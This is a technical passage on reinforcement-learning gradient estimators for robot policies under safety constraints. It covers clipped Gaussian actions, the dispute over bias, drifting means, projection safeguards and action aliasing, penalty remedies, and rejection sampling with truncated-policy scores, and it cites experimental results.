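Existing code needs only a small change to its log-probability calculation, which should use $\log \Pi_\theta(\alpha)$ for proposals at or below the lower bound $\alpha$ and $\log(1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta))$ for those at or above the upper bound $\beta$. The code should call a dedicated function for the logarithm of a tail probability, since $1 - \Pi_\theta(\beta)$ rounds to zero when the mean is far below $\beta$.

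For an action with several components, such as the torques of several motors, the learner adds up the components' scores. Fujita and Maeda's proof assumes that the components are independent given the state, as in most Gaussian policies. Eisenach and colleagues' theorem does not require independence, but with correlated components the learner needs joint tail probabilities, which are harder to compute.

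The clipped policy's score depends only on the executed action and the bounds. A dataset of only executed actions can therefore still give a correct gradient, as long as the safeguard did nothing but clip, the bounds are known and the code uses this score. The policy's original, unclipped actions are still worth logging for diagnosis.

If part of the reward depends on the proposed action, for example a penalty for proposing something far out of bounds, the reward is no longer constant over each tail. In this case, Fujita and Maeda split the estimate, multiplying the immediate reward by the Gaussian score of the proposed action and the later return by the clipped policy's score.

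PPO uses probability ratios, which can differ between the Gaussian and the clipped policy. Suppose an update moves $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The Gaussian ratio is 1.07 for a proposal of 1.2 and 1.28 for a proposal of 3, even though the environment received 1 both times. Under the clipped policy, both have a ratio of 1.12. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO's ratio clipping therefore affects only the Gaussian ratio for the proposal of 3. Once ratio clipping takes effect, PPO with Gaussian ratios and PPO with clipped-policy ratios can differ in their average update as well as in noise.

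### Why papers disagree about Gaussian bias

In *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017) wrote that bounded actions introduce a bias when the policy is Gaussian. They proposed the Beta distribution, which has bounded support, as a bias-free alternative. A year later, Fujita and Maeda proved that the usual estimator is unbiased. Later papers have still repeated the claim of bias, though not always with the same meaning.

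Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, reproduce a formula for the bias that they attribute to Chou and colleagues. For bounds $-h$ and $h$, the part from the upper tail is

$$\int_h^\infty \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,h) - Q(s,u)\big]\,du,$$

with a matching term for the lower tail. The score is that of the proposed action, as in the usual estimator. Everything depends on what $Q(s,u)$ means for a proposal outside the bounds. If it is the value of proposing $u$ to an environment that clips, then $Q(s,u) = Q(s,h)$, the bracket is zero and there is no bias. If it is the value $u$ would have in a world without bounds, the bracket is not zero. The formula then measures the distance to the gradient of a different objective.

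In the numerical problem, the unbounded objective has a gradient of 1. The upper tail lowers this by 0.31 and the lower tail by 0.07, so the usual estimator averages 0.625. A designer should want 0.625 because the robot can't execute an action of 1.7, however much training data it has.

In *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard. They used a Beta policy partly because they considered a Gaussian policy biased. Their derivation also cites Chou and colleagues, but it evaluates the Gaussian score at the *executed* action, which does make the estimator biased for the clipped system.

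| Source of the claim | Objective | Action scored | True gradient | Estimator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujita and Maeda: unbiased | Return with clipping | Proposed | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Petrazzini and Antonelo: biased | Return without bounds | Proposed | 1 | 0.625 |
| Liu and colleagues: biased | Return with clipping | Executed | 0.625 | 0.45 |

(The last row uses the exact baseline, since the derivation is written in terms of advantages.)

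Fujita and Maeda are right about the estimator that most people use. Liu and colleagues' derivation identifies a real coding error, but the consequences they draw from it are less convincing. They argue that the bias pushes the policy towards actions beyond the valid range, but in the numerical problem the faulty estimator pushes outward less than the correct gradient does. They also describe a feedback loop in which a wider distribution produces more distant proposals, whose larger squared distance from the mean widens the distribution further. That argument uses the score of the proposed action, which is unbiased and, in the numerical problem, narrows the distribution on average.

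Their Gaussian policies failed to learn to skateboard, but this is not evidence of a biased gradient, because a Beta policy also explores differently than a Gaussian one.

Clipping can still distort the gradient in real systems if the learner's critic takes an action as input and the code feeds it the proposed action. A critic trained only on executed actions has not been trained on 1.7 and may value that action more highly than the action 1, in which case the bracket in the formula is no longer zero. Eisenach and colleagues also note that whether clipping causes bias depends on how the action-value function is modelled. A state-value critic, as in standard PPO and A2C, avoids the problem.

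### The 2018 experiments

Fujita and Maeda first tested their estimator on one-step problems where the best action was zero and each update used five sampled actions. Policies learned faster with it than with the usual estimator at every setting they tried. The advantage was larger when the policy started with a wide spread or a distant mean, and it persisted with 100 action dimensions. With 100 samples per update, the learning curves were hard to tell apart. The measured difference in noise between the estimators was also small for narrow policies, which rarely produce out-of-bounds actions.

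They then trained PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy) on ten simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each combination ran for a million steps with 50 random seeds, and the score was the average return over all of training. By the p-values in their results, the clipped-action estimator was significantly better on seven of the ten tasks with PPO and on four with TRPO, and made no significant difference on the others. The paper's text instead gives the counts as three and seven.

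Three of the harder tasks were also run for ten million steps. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 17 controls, the score rose from 3107 to 3650 with PPO and from 2744 to 3353 with TRPO. On HumanoidStandup with PPO, the score fell from 105,290 to 101,826, with a p-value of 0.028.

Fujita and Maeda suggest that PPO gained more because noise affects it more, as it updates on batches of 64 actions, compared with 5,000 for TRPO. Their 2018 results come from small networks with settings tuned for the usual estimator. The results support using the clipped-action estimator as a low-overhead default for fixed bounds, but not expecting a gain on every task.

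### Means that drift past the bounds

The mean can leave the interval even when the gradient is correct. In the numerical problem, training keeps moving the mean outward, even past 1, and the table shows what happens as it does if $\sigma$ stays at 1.

| $\mu$ | Proposals executed as 1 | Average reward | Gradient for $\mu$ | Gradient for $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 10.33 | 0.625 | −0.22 |
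| 1 | 50% | 10.61 | 0.477 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 84% | 10.92 | 0.157 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 98% | 10.99 | 0.023 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 99.997% | 11.00 | 0.00003 | −0.0001 |

A policy can execute 1 reliably by moving its mean near 1 and shrinking its spread, or by keeping its spread and moving its mean far above 1. Once the mean is far enough away, the spread hardly affects what the robot does, and the gradient for $\sigma$ disappears too. At $\mu = 5$, only about one proposal in 32,000 lands inside the interval, so the policy has stopped exploring even though its $\sigma$ is still 1. If the best action in that state later changes to 0.3, the agent is unlikely to discover the change.

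Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, observed this drift with standard PPO on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running simulation with actions between −1 and 1. The largest means in a trained policy reached 3 to 5 in absolute value. They describe a feedback loop in which a policy that often executes boundary actions fills its training data with them, so those actions get more chances to be reinforced unless they are clearly bad. They call this tendency "boundary action bias", though it is not a bias of the gradient. They measure it by the probability that a proposed action falls outside the bounds.

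The clipped-action estimator doesn't prevent the drift either, since it follows the same average gradient with less noise. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with it used boundary actions about as often as those trained with the usual estimator. When the policy's mean is far outside the bounds, the usual estimator still multiplies noisy returns by Gaussian scores of ordinary size, so the mean moves at random and may drift back. The clipped policy's score is almost zero there, so the mean barely moves. The lower-variance estimator can therefore make it harder for a policy to leave the wrong bound once it has settled there.

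The harm from the drift depends on the task. Lee and colleagues raised the share of boundary actions with an entropy bonus, and then by allowing only boundary actions. Returns tended to fall as the share rose, but on Swimmer and Hopper the pattern was weaker or reversed. Swimmer, a snake-like body, seems to need large movements. Both changes also alter exploration in other ways, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the drift.

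### Finding and limiting the drift

Lee and colleagues propose measuring the share of executed actions that are within 1% of a bound (above 0.99 in absolute value for bounds of −1 and 1). With clipped Gaussian policies, this share was roughly 10–30% on five locomotion tasks and rose during training. It was near 50% on tasks with 38 to 61 action dimensions and fell to almost zero on two tasks that required precise arm movements.

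A high share does not prove that the mean has drifted, because full throttle may be the right action. These quantities help to tell the cases apart:

- **The means themselves.** Log them for each action dimension, along with the share that lie outside the bounds. Executed actions alone cannot distinguish a mean of 1.1 with a small spread from a mean of 5 with a large one.
- **The standard deviation.** It normally falls as a policy settles. Lee and colleagues found that the fall stalled where boundary actions were common.
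- **The entropy.** Most code reports the entropy of the Gaussian, which depends on $\sigma$ and not on $\mu$. It can look healthy while the executed action is practically constant.
- **The measured policy change.** Moving $\mu$ from 5 to 5.1 changes the Gaussian as much as moving it from 0 to 0.1, but it changes almost nothing that the robot does. An algorithm that limits the change in the Gaussian can use up its allowance on such moves.

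Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, compare the drift to *integrator windup* in control engineering. An integrator is a part of a controller that accumulates past error. When a motor is already at its limit, the accumulated error can keep growing without any effect, and the controller then takes a long time to recover. Their remedy is a penalty on means near or beyond the bounds. With actions scaled to run from −1 to 1, it is

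$$c \sum_j \max\big(|\mu_j| - 0.9,\ 0\big)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the action dimensions. The algorithm doubles the weight $c$ when the average penalty is well above a target and halves it when the penalty is well below.

In a test of the penalty with PPO, a simulated space shuttle had to glide as far in latitude as possible during re-entry. It reached 29.96 degrees with the penalty and 24.72 degrees without it. Over 1,000 varied starting conditions, the shuttle missed its required final state 0 times with the penalty and 7 times without it. In the runs without the penalty, the mean drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never came back. The effect is large, but it comes from one task.

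The penalty changes the objective, so maximizing the new objective no longer maximizes the average reward. In the numerical problem with $c = 1$ and $\sigma$ fixed at 1, the mean settles at about 1.12 and the average reward at 10.66, whereas a mean far outside the bounds would give almost 11. If $\sigma$ can also adapt, the policy can recover much of that loss by learning to narrow its spread, since the gradient for $\sigma$ at that point is −0.35.

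## Projecting actions onto a safe set that changes with the state

Fixed bounds on each motor are the simplest kind of safety rule. Many rules instead depend on the state and tie several parts of an action together. How fast a robot may drive towards a wall, for example, depends on how far away the wall is. The usual safeguard for such rules is *closest-point projection*, which executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one:

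$$a = P(u) = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \tfrac12 \|a' - u\|^2.$$

Let $\mathcal{A}(s)$ be the safe set in state $s$. The safeguard leaves proposed actions inside this set unchanged. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, exactly one safe action is nearest to each proposed action. Unless the set has a simple shape such as a box, the safeguard has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

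### Where the safe set comes from

An action can break no rule now and still make a later collision unavoidable. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore separate the limits that must hold at each moment from the safe set, whose actions leave the system able to respect those limits forever. Engineers have several ways to compute such a set:

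- Reachability analysis works out every state that an action could lead to, given bounded disturbances, and allows the action only if all of them are safe.
- A control barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. The action must satisfy $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$, so $h$ may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it.
- Predictive control plans ahead from the current state and allows an action only if a safe continuation exists.

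For a robot that commands its own velocity, $h$ could be the distance to a wall minus a margin. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and $h$ is half a metre, the robot may approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second. The rule is linear in the action, and the speed limit falls as the robot gets closer.

The safe set can also be empty. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses barrier functions to keep teams of robots apart. When the robots command accelerations, a robot's momentum can carry it into a state where no available acceleration satisfies the barrier condition. The filter then allows a violation with a penalty, so it doesn't give a hard guarantee in that state.

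### Projecting the minimiser of a learned cost

Suppose the robot's action has two coordinates, its speed towards the wall and its speed along it, and the first may not exceed 1. A learned cost function gives each action $a = (a_1, a_2)$ the cost

$$(a_1-2)^2 + 1.6\,(a_1-2)(a_2-0.3) + (a_2-0.3)^2,$$

which is lowest at (2, 0.3). Projecting that action gives (1, 0.3), with a cost of 1. The best safe action is (1, 1.1), with a cost of 0.36. Once the robot has to approach more slowly, it pays to move faster along the wall, and projection ignores this because it measures only distance.

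Gros and colleagues make this objection to using projection with Q-learning. They propose minimising the learned cost directly over the safe set, both when choosing an action and when computing the learning target. They add that a cost function fitted only to safe actions may be inaccurate outside the set, so an unconstrained minimum found there may be meaningless.

A policy-gradient learner can avoid the problem if it has the right gradient, because it can optimise the return of the *projected* policy. It may learn to propose (1, 1.1) or (2, 1.1), which both project to the same action.

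### The null-space correction

For a deterministic policy $u = \mu_\theta(s)$, the chain rule brings in the derivative of the projection:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a q(s,a)\big|_{a=P(u)}\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the value function of the projected policy. When the proposal is safe, $M$ is the identity matrix. Otherwise, for linear constraints, $M = NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions parallel to all the active constraints (those whose boundaries contain the executed action). Multiplying a vector by $M$ removes its components normal to those constraints.

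Let the robot propose (2, 0.3), so that it executes (1, 0.3). Suppose the critic's gradient at the executed action is (−0.8, 0.5), which means that the robot would do better to approach the wall more slowly and move along it faster. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inward part has disappeared, so training changes the second coordinate but leaves the first at 2. The robot keeps approaching the wall at the highest speed allowed.

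This gradient is correct, because lowering the first coordinate from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change what the robot does. Learning still stalls, as it does when a mean drifts far past a clipping bound, because the proposal has to move by more than 1 before the robot's action changes.

If two such constraints are active at a corner of a two-dimensional set, $M$ is zero and the whole gradient disappears. Curved boundaries also weaken the directions that survive. The general formula is

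$$M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top,$$

where $H$ is the identity plus a term for the curvature of the active constraints. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal lies 4 units from its centre, $M$ divides the gradient along the edge by 4.

Gros and colleagues warn that leaving $M$ out generally biases the gradient. In the example, the faulty gradient is (−0.8, 0.5), which happens to bring the proposal back inside. But if the critic's gradient were (0.8, 0.5), the same code would keep pushing the proposal outward. This would do no harm in this state, but a neural network shares its parameters between states, so the push could also change actions in other states.

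### Stochastic policies

For a stochastic policy, the learner can estimate the gradient without bias and without a matrix by multiplying the score of the proposed action by the advantage of the executed action under the projected policy. The same is true for any black-box safeguard that does not depend on $\theta$. Gros and colleagues proved the projection case differently. They replaced the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation, showed that its volume-change factor does not contain $\theta$, and let the approximation error go to zero. The result does not cover a predictive filter that uses the policy's current parameters in its planning objective.

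Randomness in the policy restores part of the gradient lost to projection. Suppose the robot's proposals have mean (2, 0.3) and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the value has slope (−0.8, 0.5) everywhere in the safe set. About 16% of proposals land inside the set, so the gradient for the mean's first coordinate is −0.13. With a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one proposal in 2,300 lands inside, and the gradient shrinks to −0.0003. A policy whose spread shrinks while its mean is still outside the set can therefore get stuck, much like a deterministic one.

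### Action aliasing

Markgraf and colleagues use the term *action aliasing* for the loss of information when projection maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the example, (1.1, 0.3), (2, 0.3) and (40, 0.3) all become (1, 0.3), so they lead to the same distribution of rewards and next states. If the second coordinate also had an upper limit of 1, every proposal with both coordinates above 1 would become (1, 1).

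The form of the problem depends on where the designer places the safeguard. If it is in the environment, the critic takes the proposed action as input. Unsafe proposals along the same normal to the safe set's boundary all project to the same action and so have the same true value, which means an accurate critic is flat in that direction. An inaccurate critic has some slope there, which may happen to lead the policy back into the safe set.

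If the safeguard is in the policy, the critic takes the executed action as input and can have a useful slope. But the learner loses the inward direction when it differentiates through the projection, because $M$ is *rank-deficient*, meaning that it maps at least one direction to zero. A better critic does not fix this. Markgraf and colleagues think this loss is why TD3 had more trouble with the safeguard in the policy.

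Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) measured how projection removes gradient in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They trained DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, to distribute 150 bicycles among five stations, with a differentiable projection as the policy's last layer. The gradient with respect to the projected action was never zero during training, but the gradient with respect to the unprojected action was close to zero most of the time, and the policy learned almost nothing.

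The method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its critic only projected actions, both in the policy update and in the critic's learning target. This avoids a mismatch in a simpler version, which trained the critic on executed actions but differentiated it at the proposed action. The same mismatch can occur with clipping.

Aliasing affects whether a gradient learner finds the best policy but not the return that policy can achieve, so it is consistent with Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters.

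### Remedies that penalise intervention

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the safeguard changes an action, usually $w\|u-a\|^2$ with a weight $w$. Aliased proposals then have different rewards, because the penalty is larger for proposals farther from the executed action. In the one-dimensional numerical problem with clipping, the gradient at $\mu = 5$ is 0.00003 without a penalty and about −8 with $w = 1$.

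Like the penalty on means beyond the bounds, this changes the objective, which becomes the return minus all discounted penalties. If $\sigma$ stays at 1 in the numerical problem, the mean settles at 1.86 with a weight of 0.1, and the average reward before subtracting the penalty is 10.89. With a weight of 1, the mean settles at 0.77 and the average reward is 10.49.

However, the penalty need not change the best policy, because a policy that proposes exactly the best safe action receives no penalty and loses no reward. The penalty reduces the reward a policy earns when the policy has to stay random, when its network cannot represent the best safe action, or when the penalty's weight is so large that the reward has little influence on training.

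A reward penalty suits a safeguard in the environment. When the safeguard is in the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the direction that $M$ removes, so designers often add a *distance loss*, $w\|u-P(u)\|^2$, to the policy's training loss. At (2, 0.3) this loss pulls the first coordinate inward with strength $2w$. The pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance, so on its own it brings the proposal up to the boundary but not across. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a similar correction when training a policy on recorded demonstrations, regressing the policy's outputs towards their projections.

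The distance loss also changes the objective, and it counts only the current intervention. If driving close to obstacles now will trigger the safeguard repeatedly later, the loss does not reflect that. Markgraf and colleagues therefore proposed a *penalty critic*, a second network that predicts the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a proposed action. The policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,M(s)\,\nabla_a q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_u q_{\text{pen}}(s,u)\big].$$

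The second term does not pass through the projection, so it keeps its component pointing into the safe set. It can also move the proposal well into the interior if that avoids later interventions. The objective is the same as with a reward penalty.

### Updates that bypass the projection's derivative

Lin and colleagues leave the objective alone and change the update. Their method is based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a point within a constrained set by moving it part of the way towards another point of the set. For each state in a batch, the learner does the following:

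1. It projects the policy's output onto the safe set and computes the critic's gradient there.
2. It finds the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that gradient.
3. It moves the projected action a fraction of the way towards that safe action, which gives a *reference action*.
4. It takes one gradient step to reduce the squared distance between the policy's unprojected output and the reference action.

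Suppose both coordinates in the example must lie between −1 and 1. The critic's gradient of (−0.8, 0.5) selects the corner (−1, 1), and moving a tenth of the way there from the projected action (1, 0.3) gives the reference action (0.8, 0.37). Regression then pulls the proposal from (2, 0.3) towards (0.8, 0.37). Because reference actions are always safe, the proposal moves back towards the set even when the critic's gradient points outward.

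Lin and colleagues proved that no update makes the policy worse and that the process approaches a stationary point, provided that the number of states is finite, each state has its own adjustable action, and the values are exact. The proof does not extend to their neural-network version.

Softening the projection is another way to keep the inward signal. During training, *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard constraint with a finite penalty of weight $\kappa$ on violations. For one linear constraint, this multiplies the inward part of the gradient by $1/(1+\kappa)$ instead of zero. With $\kappa = 4$, the example's proposal moves to (1.2, 0.3), and an inward signal of −0.8 becomes −0.16.

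The softly projected action is still unsafe, so Li and colleagues use it only as the centre of the distribution from which they sample proposals, and they project each sample exactly before executing it. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.3, moving the centre from 2 to 1.2 would raise the share of safe proposals from one in 2,300 to one in four. They drop the soft projection after training, so the policy they optimise differs slightly from the one they deploy. With a single linear constraint and no sampling noise, both policies execute the same action, which is (1, 0.3) in the example.

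### The 2025 comparison

Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty-based remedies in the same experiments that compared the two placements of the safeguard. In the pendulum and quadrotor tasks, the agent has to balance at a point well inside the safe region, so safety and performance rarely conflict. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set. The energy task is to run a household's battery and heat pump, trading electricity cost against indoor temperature.

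The penalty weights tried were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean test returns for TD3 with the best weight for each remedy, and higher is better. The last column gives the computing time of the plain differentiable projection relative to that of the same safeguard in the environment.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic | Relative time |
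|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Both policy-side remedies improved on plain differentiable projection in every task. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the two balancing tasks and the energy task, but worse on navigation. This is consistent with how the two methods work, since a penalty critic can move proposals into the interior of the safe set, which helps little when the best action is on the boundary.

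The reward penalty clearly helped TD3 only on the quadrotor, where it gave the highest mean return of all. On the pendulum, a penalty weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated interventions, but returns fell to between −21 and −23 because the agent had learned to avoid the safeguard at the expense of the task.

These numbers are somewhat biased towards the remedies, because each remedy's weight was chosen from four options using the test returns. The results also vary widely between runs. On the quadrotor, for example, the standard deviation was more than 10 for both the reward penalty and the penalty critic, whose means differ by only 1.5.

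A2C can also stall, even though its score-function gradient is correct. On the pendulum without a remedy, its mean return was −177, with an average of 170 interventions. A reward penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25 and cut interventions to 0.5. A distance loss on the policy's mean raised the return further, to between −8.02 and −7 at every weight. Markgraf and colleagues write that penalties usually outperform the distance loss for A2C, as they did on the quadrotor (−50 against −59).

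No remedy helped A2C on navigation. The return was −19 without one, −22 with the smallest reward penalty and −56 with the largest. With weights of 1 and 2, the safeguard intervened 100 times on average, up from 57 without a penalty. A squared-distance penalty costs little for frequent small corrections, which may be part of the explanation. In any case, a larger penalty does not guarantee fewer interventions. (For the energy task, the paper lists identical distance-loss results for TD3 and A2C at all four weights, which looks like a copying error, so they are no basis for comparison.)

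For TD3, the results support starting with the safeguard in the environment and no penalty, because this needs neither a penalty weight nor a derivative of the projection. Differentiable projection with a remedy can reach a higher return, but training took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long across all versions of differentiable projection. The extra time was smallest on navigation, where the safeguard only has to check whether a single action lies in a set. On the other tasks, it has to check that a set of possible next states lies inside another set.

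### Evidence from other learners

Lin and colleagues compared their Frank–Wolfe method with several projection methods, using five random seeds. In one task, the simulated runner HalfCheetah had a limit on its total power, so the allowed torques depended on how fast its joints were turning. The Frank–Wolfe method reached an average return of 6513, compared with 4874 for SAC with projection, 3065 for DDPG with projection and a reward penalty, and 1399 for DDPG with a differentiable projection layer. The limit was broken by 3% of the Frank–Wolfe method's proposals and more than 75% of SAC's. Markgraf and colleagues did not include the Frank–Wolfe method in their comparison, so we don't know how it would perform against a penalty critic.

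Aliasing also affects learners that differentiate a simulator instead of a critic. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested one called SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic) with ten seeds per setting. On the quadrotor, its return fell from −157 without a safeguard to −333 with projection. Adding a distance loss brought the return back to about its level without a safeguard. On the pendulum, which has a one-dimensional action, projection removes the entire gradient of an unsafe proposal. Two of the ten pendulum runs with projection never converged, compared with one when the distance loss was added and one without a safeguard. The reported returns exclude runs that failed to converge, so they understate this kind of failure.

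Walter and colleagues also tested a *ray mask*, which moves every action, including safe ones, towards the centre of the safe set by an amount that depends on its distance. Its derivative keeps all directions but weakens the one towards the centre. With SHAC on the quadrotor, it did better than plain projection (−251). When they replaced its derivative with the identity matrix, which ignores the safeguard in the gradient, five of 30 runs across the three tasks failed to converge, whereas none did with the correct derivative. Using the identity matrix also leads to the wrong point on the boundary if the best action overall is unsafe.

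Projection can help or hurt learning. With PPO, it raised the pendulum return from −596 to −10 and the quadrotor return from −1710 to −402, because it kept exploration near the balance point. With SAC, the pendulum return fell from −14 to −1083 under projection, and the critic's error kept growing.

Li and colleagues tested soft projection on three simulated robots carrying a shared load through nine courses. Exact filtering alone cut collisions by 98.5% but reduced the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. Adding soft projection returned the success rate to about 68%, nearly halved the share of the policy's raw actions that broke a constraint, and reduced the corrections by 85%.

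Gadipudi and colleagues wanted policies that would stay safe without the filter. Aliasing is especially harmful to this goal because a critic trained only on filtered outcomes can assign an unsafe proposal the same value as the safe action that replaced it. SAC trained with the filter collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. Their alternative never evaluates the critic on unexecuted actions or passes a gradient through the projection. It trains the policy to imitate executed actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, and to imitate the filter's output in artificial near-collision states.

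Without the filter, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated test episodes. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting, which had three robots and four obstacles.

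## Rejecting unsafe proposals and scoring the truncated policy

Rejection redraws proposals until one is safe. Unlike projection, which has to find the nearest safe action, it only needs a test for whether an action is safe, so the safe set can have any shape.

Because the redraws use $\theta$, the learner can't treat the safeguard as a black box and score a single proposal. It needs the score of the distribution that rejection produces. Let

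$$Z_\theta(s) = \int_{\mathcal{A}(s)} \pi_\theta(u \mid s)\,du$$

be the *normalising constant*, the probability that a proposal is safe. To execute $a$ on the $k$-th draw, the policy must first make $k-1$ unsafe proposals. Adding up the cases gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-Z_\theta)^{k-1}\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{Z_\theta(s)},$$

which is the truncated policy. Its score is

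$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(s).$$

Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a policy-gradient method using this score converges to a stationary point of the truncated policy's return, under conditions on the dynamics, the policy and the step sizes.

Many implementations drop the second term. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Excluding the Irrelevant* but treated $Z$ as a constant because its gradient was intractable for the safe sets they used. They acknowledged that this introduces an "off-policy bias".

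In the numerical problem, $Z$ is 0.62 and the truncated policy's average reward is 10.14. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 0.28. The uncorrected score without a baseline gives an average gradient estimate of −3.33, which would move the mean away from the best action.

### When the missing term cancels

Averaged over accepted actions, the original score is not zero:

$$\int_{\mathcal{A}(s)} \frac{\pi_\theta}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\,da = \frac{\nabla_\theta Z_\theta}{Z_\theta} = \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta.$$

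Write $J$ for the truncated policy's average reward and $b$ for the baseline. The bias of the uncorrected estimator is then

$$(J - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta.$$

If the baseline equals $J$, the bias is zero and the uncorrected score gives the right gradient on average. Without a baseline, the bias in the numerical problem is 10.14 × (−0.36), or about −3.61. The uncorrected score also gives a gradient of −6.3 with respect to the spread $\sigma$, when the true value is −0.24, so the policy would soon stop exploring.

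This cancellation is useful beyond reinforcement learning. *Variational Rejection Sampling* (Grover, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) derives unbiased gradients for a distribution produced by rejection, using only its unnormalised density. *The Thermodynamic Variational Objective* (2019) explains a similar estimator as a covariance between the function of interest and the gradient of the unnormalised log-density. Subtracting the exact average reward turns the uncorrected estimator into a covariance of this form.

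In a task with many states, the baseline must match the truncated policy's value in each state where $\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta$ is not zero. Random error in the baseline doesn't change the average gradient if it is independent of the current action, but systematic error does. Normalising advantages over a batch doesn't remove the systematic error, because it makes the average advantage zero across the batch but not in each state.

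In the numerical problem, a baseline that is 0.79 too low cancels the entire learning signal, and a lower one reverses it. At $\mu = 3$, an error of 0.05 is enough to cancel the signal. A critic is most likely to make such errors early in training or after the policy has changed quickly.

Averaging the score over a fresh batch reveals the omission. Here the uncorrected score averages −0.36 instead of zero, and a hundred accepted actions are enough to detect the difference.

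### Entropy bonuses

An exact baseline does not repair an entropy bonus. The truncated policy's entropy is

$$H = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] + \log Z_\theta(s),$$

where the average is over accepted actions. In the numerical problem it is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for any distribution on the interval from −1 to 1. The original Gaussian's entropy is 1.42, which no policy confined to that interval could have.

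PPO code often computes the entropy bonus with the formula for the Gaussian's entropy, which is wrong for the truncated policy. In the example, this formula gives a gradient of 1 with respect to $\sigma$ instead of 0.14. Its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is zero, but the correct value is −0.12 because moving the mean inward makes the executed actions more varied. The incorrect bonus keeps widening the Gaussian even when the executed actions are already almost uniform.

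SAC instead estimates entropy from the log-probabilities of sampled actions. If the code leaves out $\log Z$, it adds $-\log Z$ to the true entropy, which rewards the policy for proposing unsafe actions. With a bonus weight of 1, this error pushes $\mu$ outward with a strength of 0.36 and $\sigma$ upward with a strength of 0.59. The error also enters the critic's learning target, because SAC counts future entropy as part of the value.

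### PPO's repeated updates

PPO has a further problem once it reuses a batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual way to compute its probability ratio, which is to subtract the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiate. For a truncated policy, the correct ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \times \frac{Z_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z_{\text{new}}(s)}.$$

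Code that uses Gaussian log-probabilities leaves out the second factor. Before the first update on a batch, both policies are the same, so the factor is 1. If updates then move $\mu$ from 0.5 to 0.6, $Z$ falls from 0.625 to 0.601 and the factor becomes 1.04. If twenty independent action components all make this move, the omitted factors multiply to 2.2.

Even in one dimension, an exact baseline no longer cancels the missing term. The stored advantages average zero under the old policy, but their average is positive under the new policy because it chooses better actions. At $\mu = 0.6$, the correct gradient of PPO's objective before ratio clipping is 0.276, while the uncorrected version gives 0.254.

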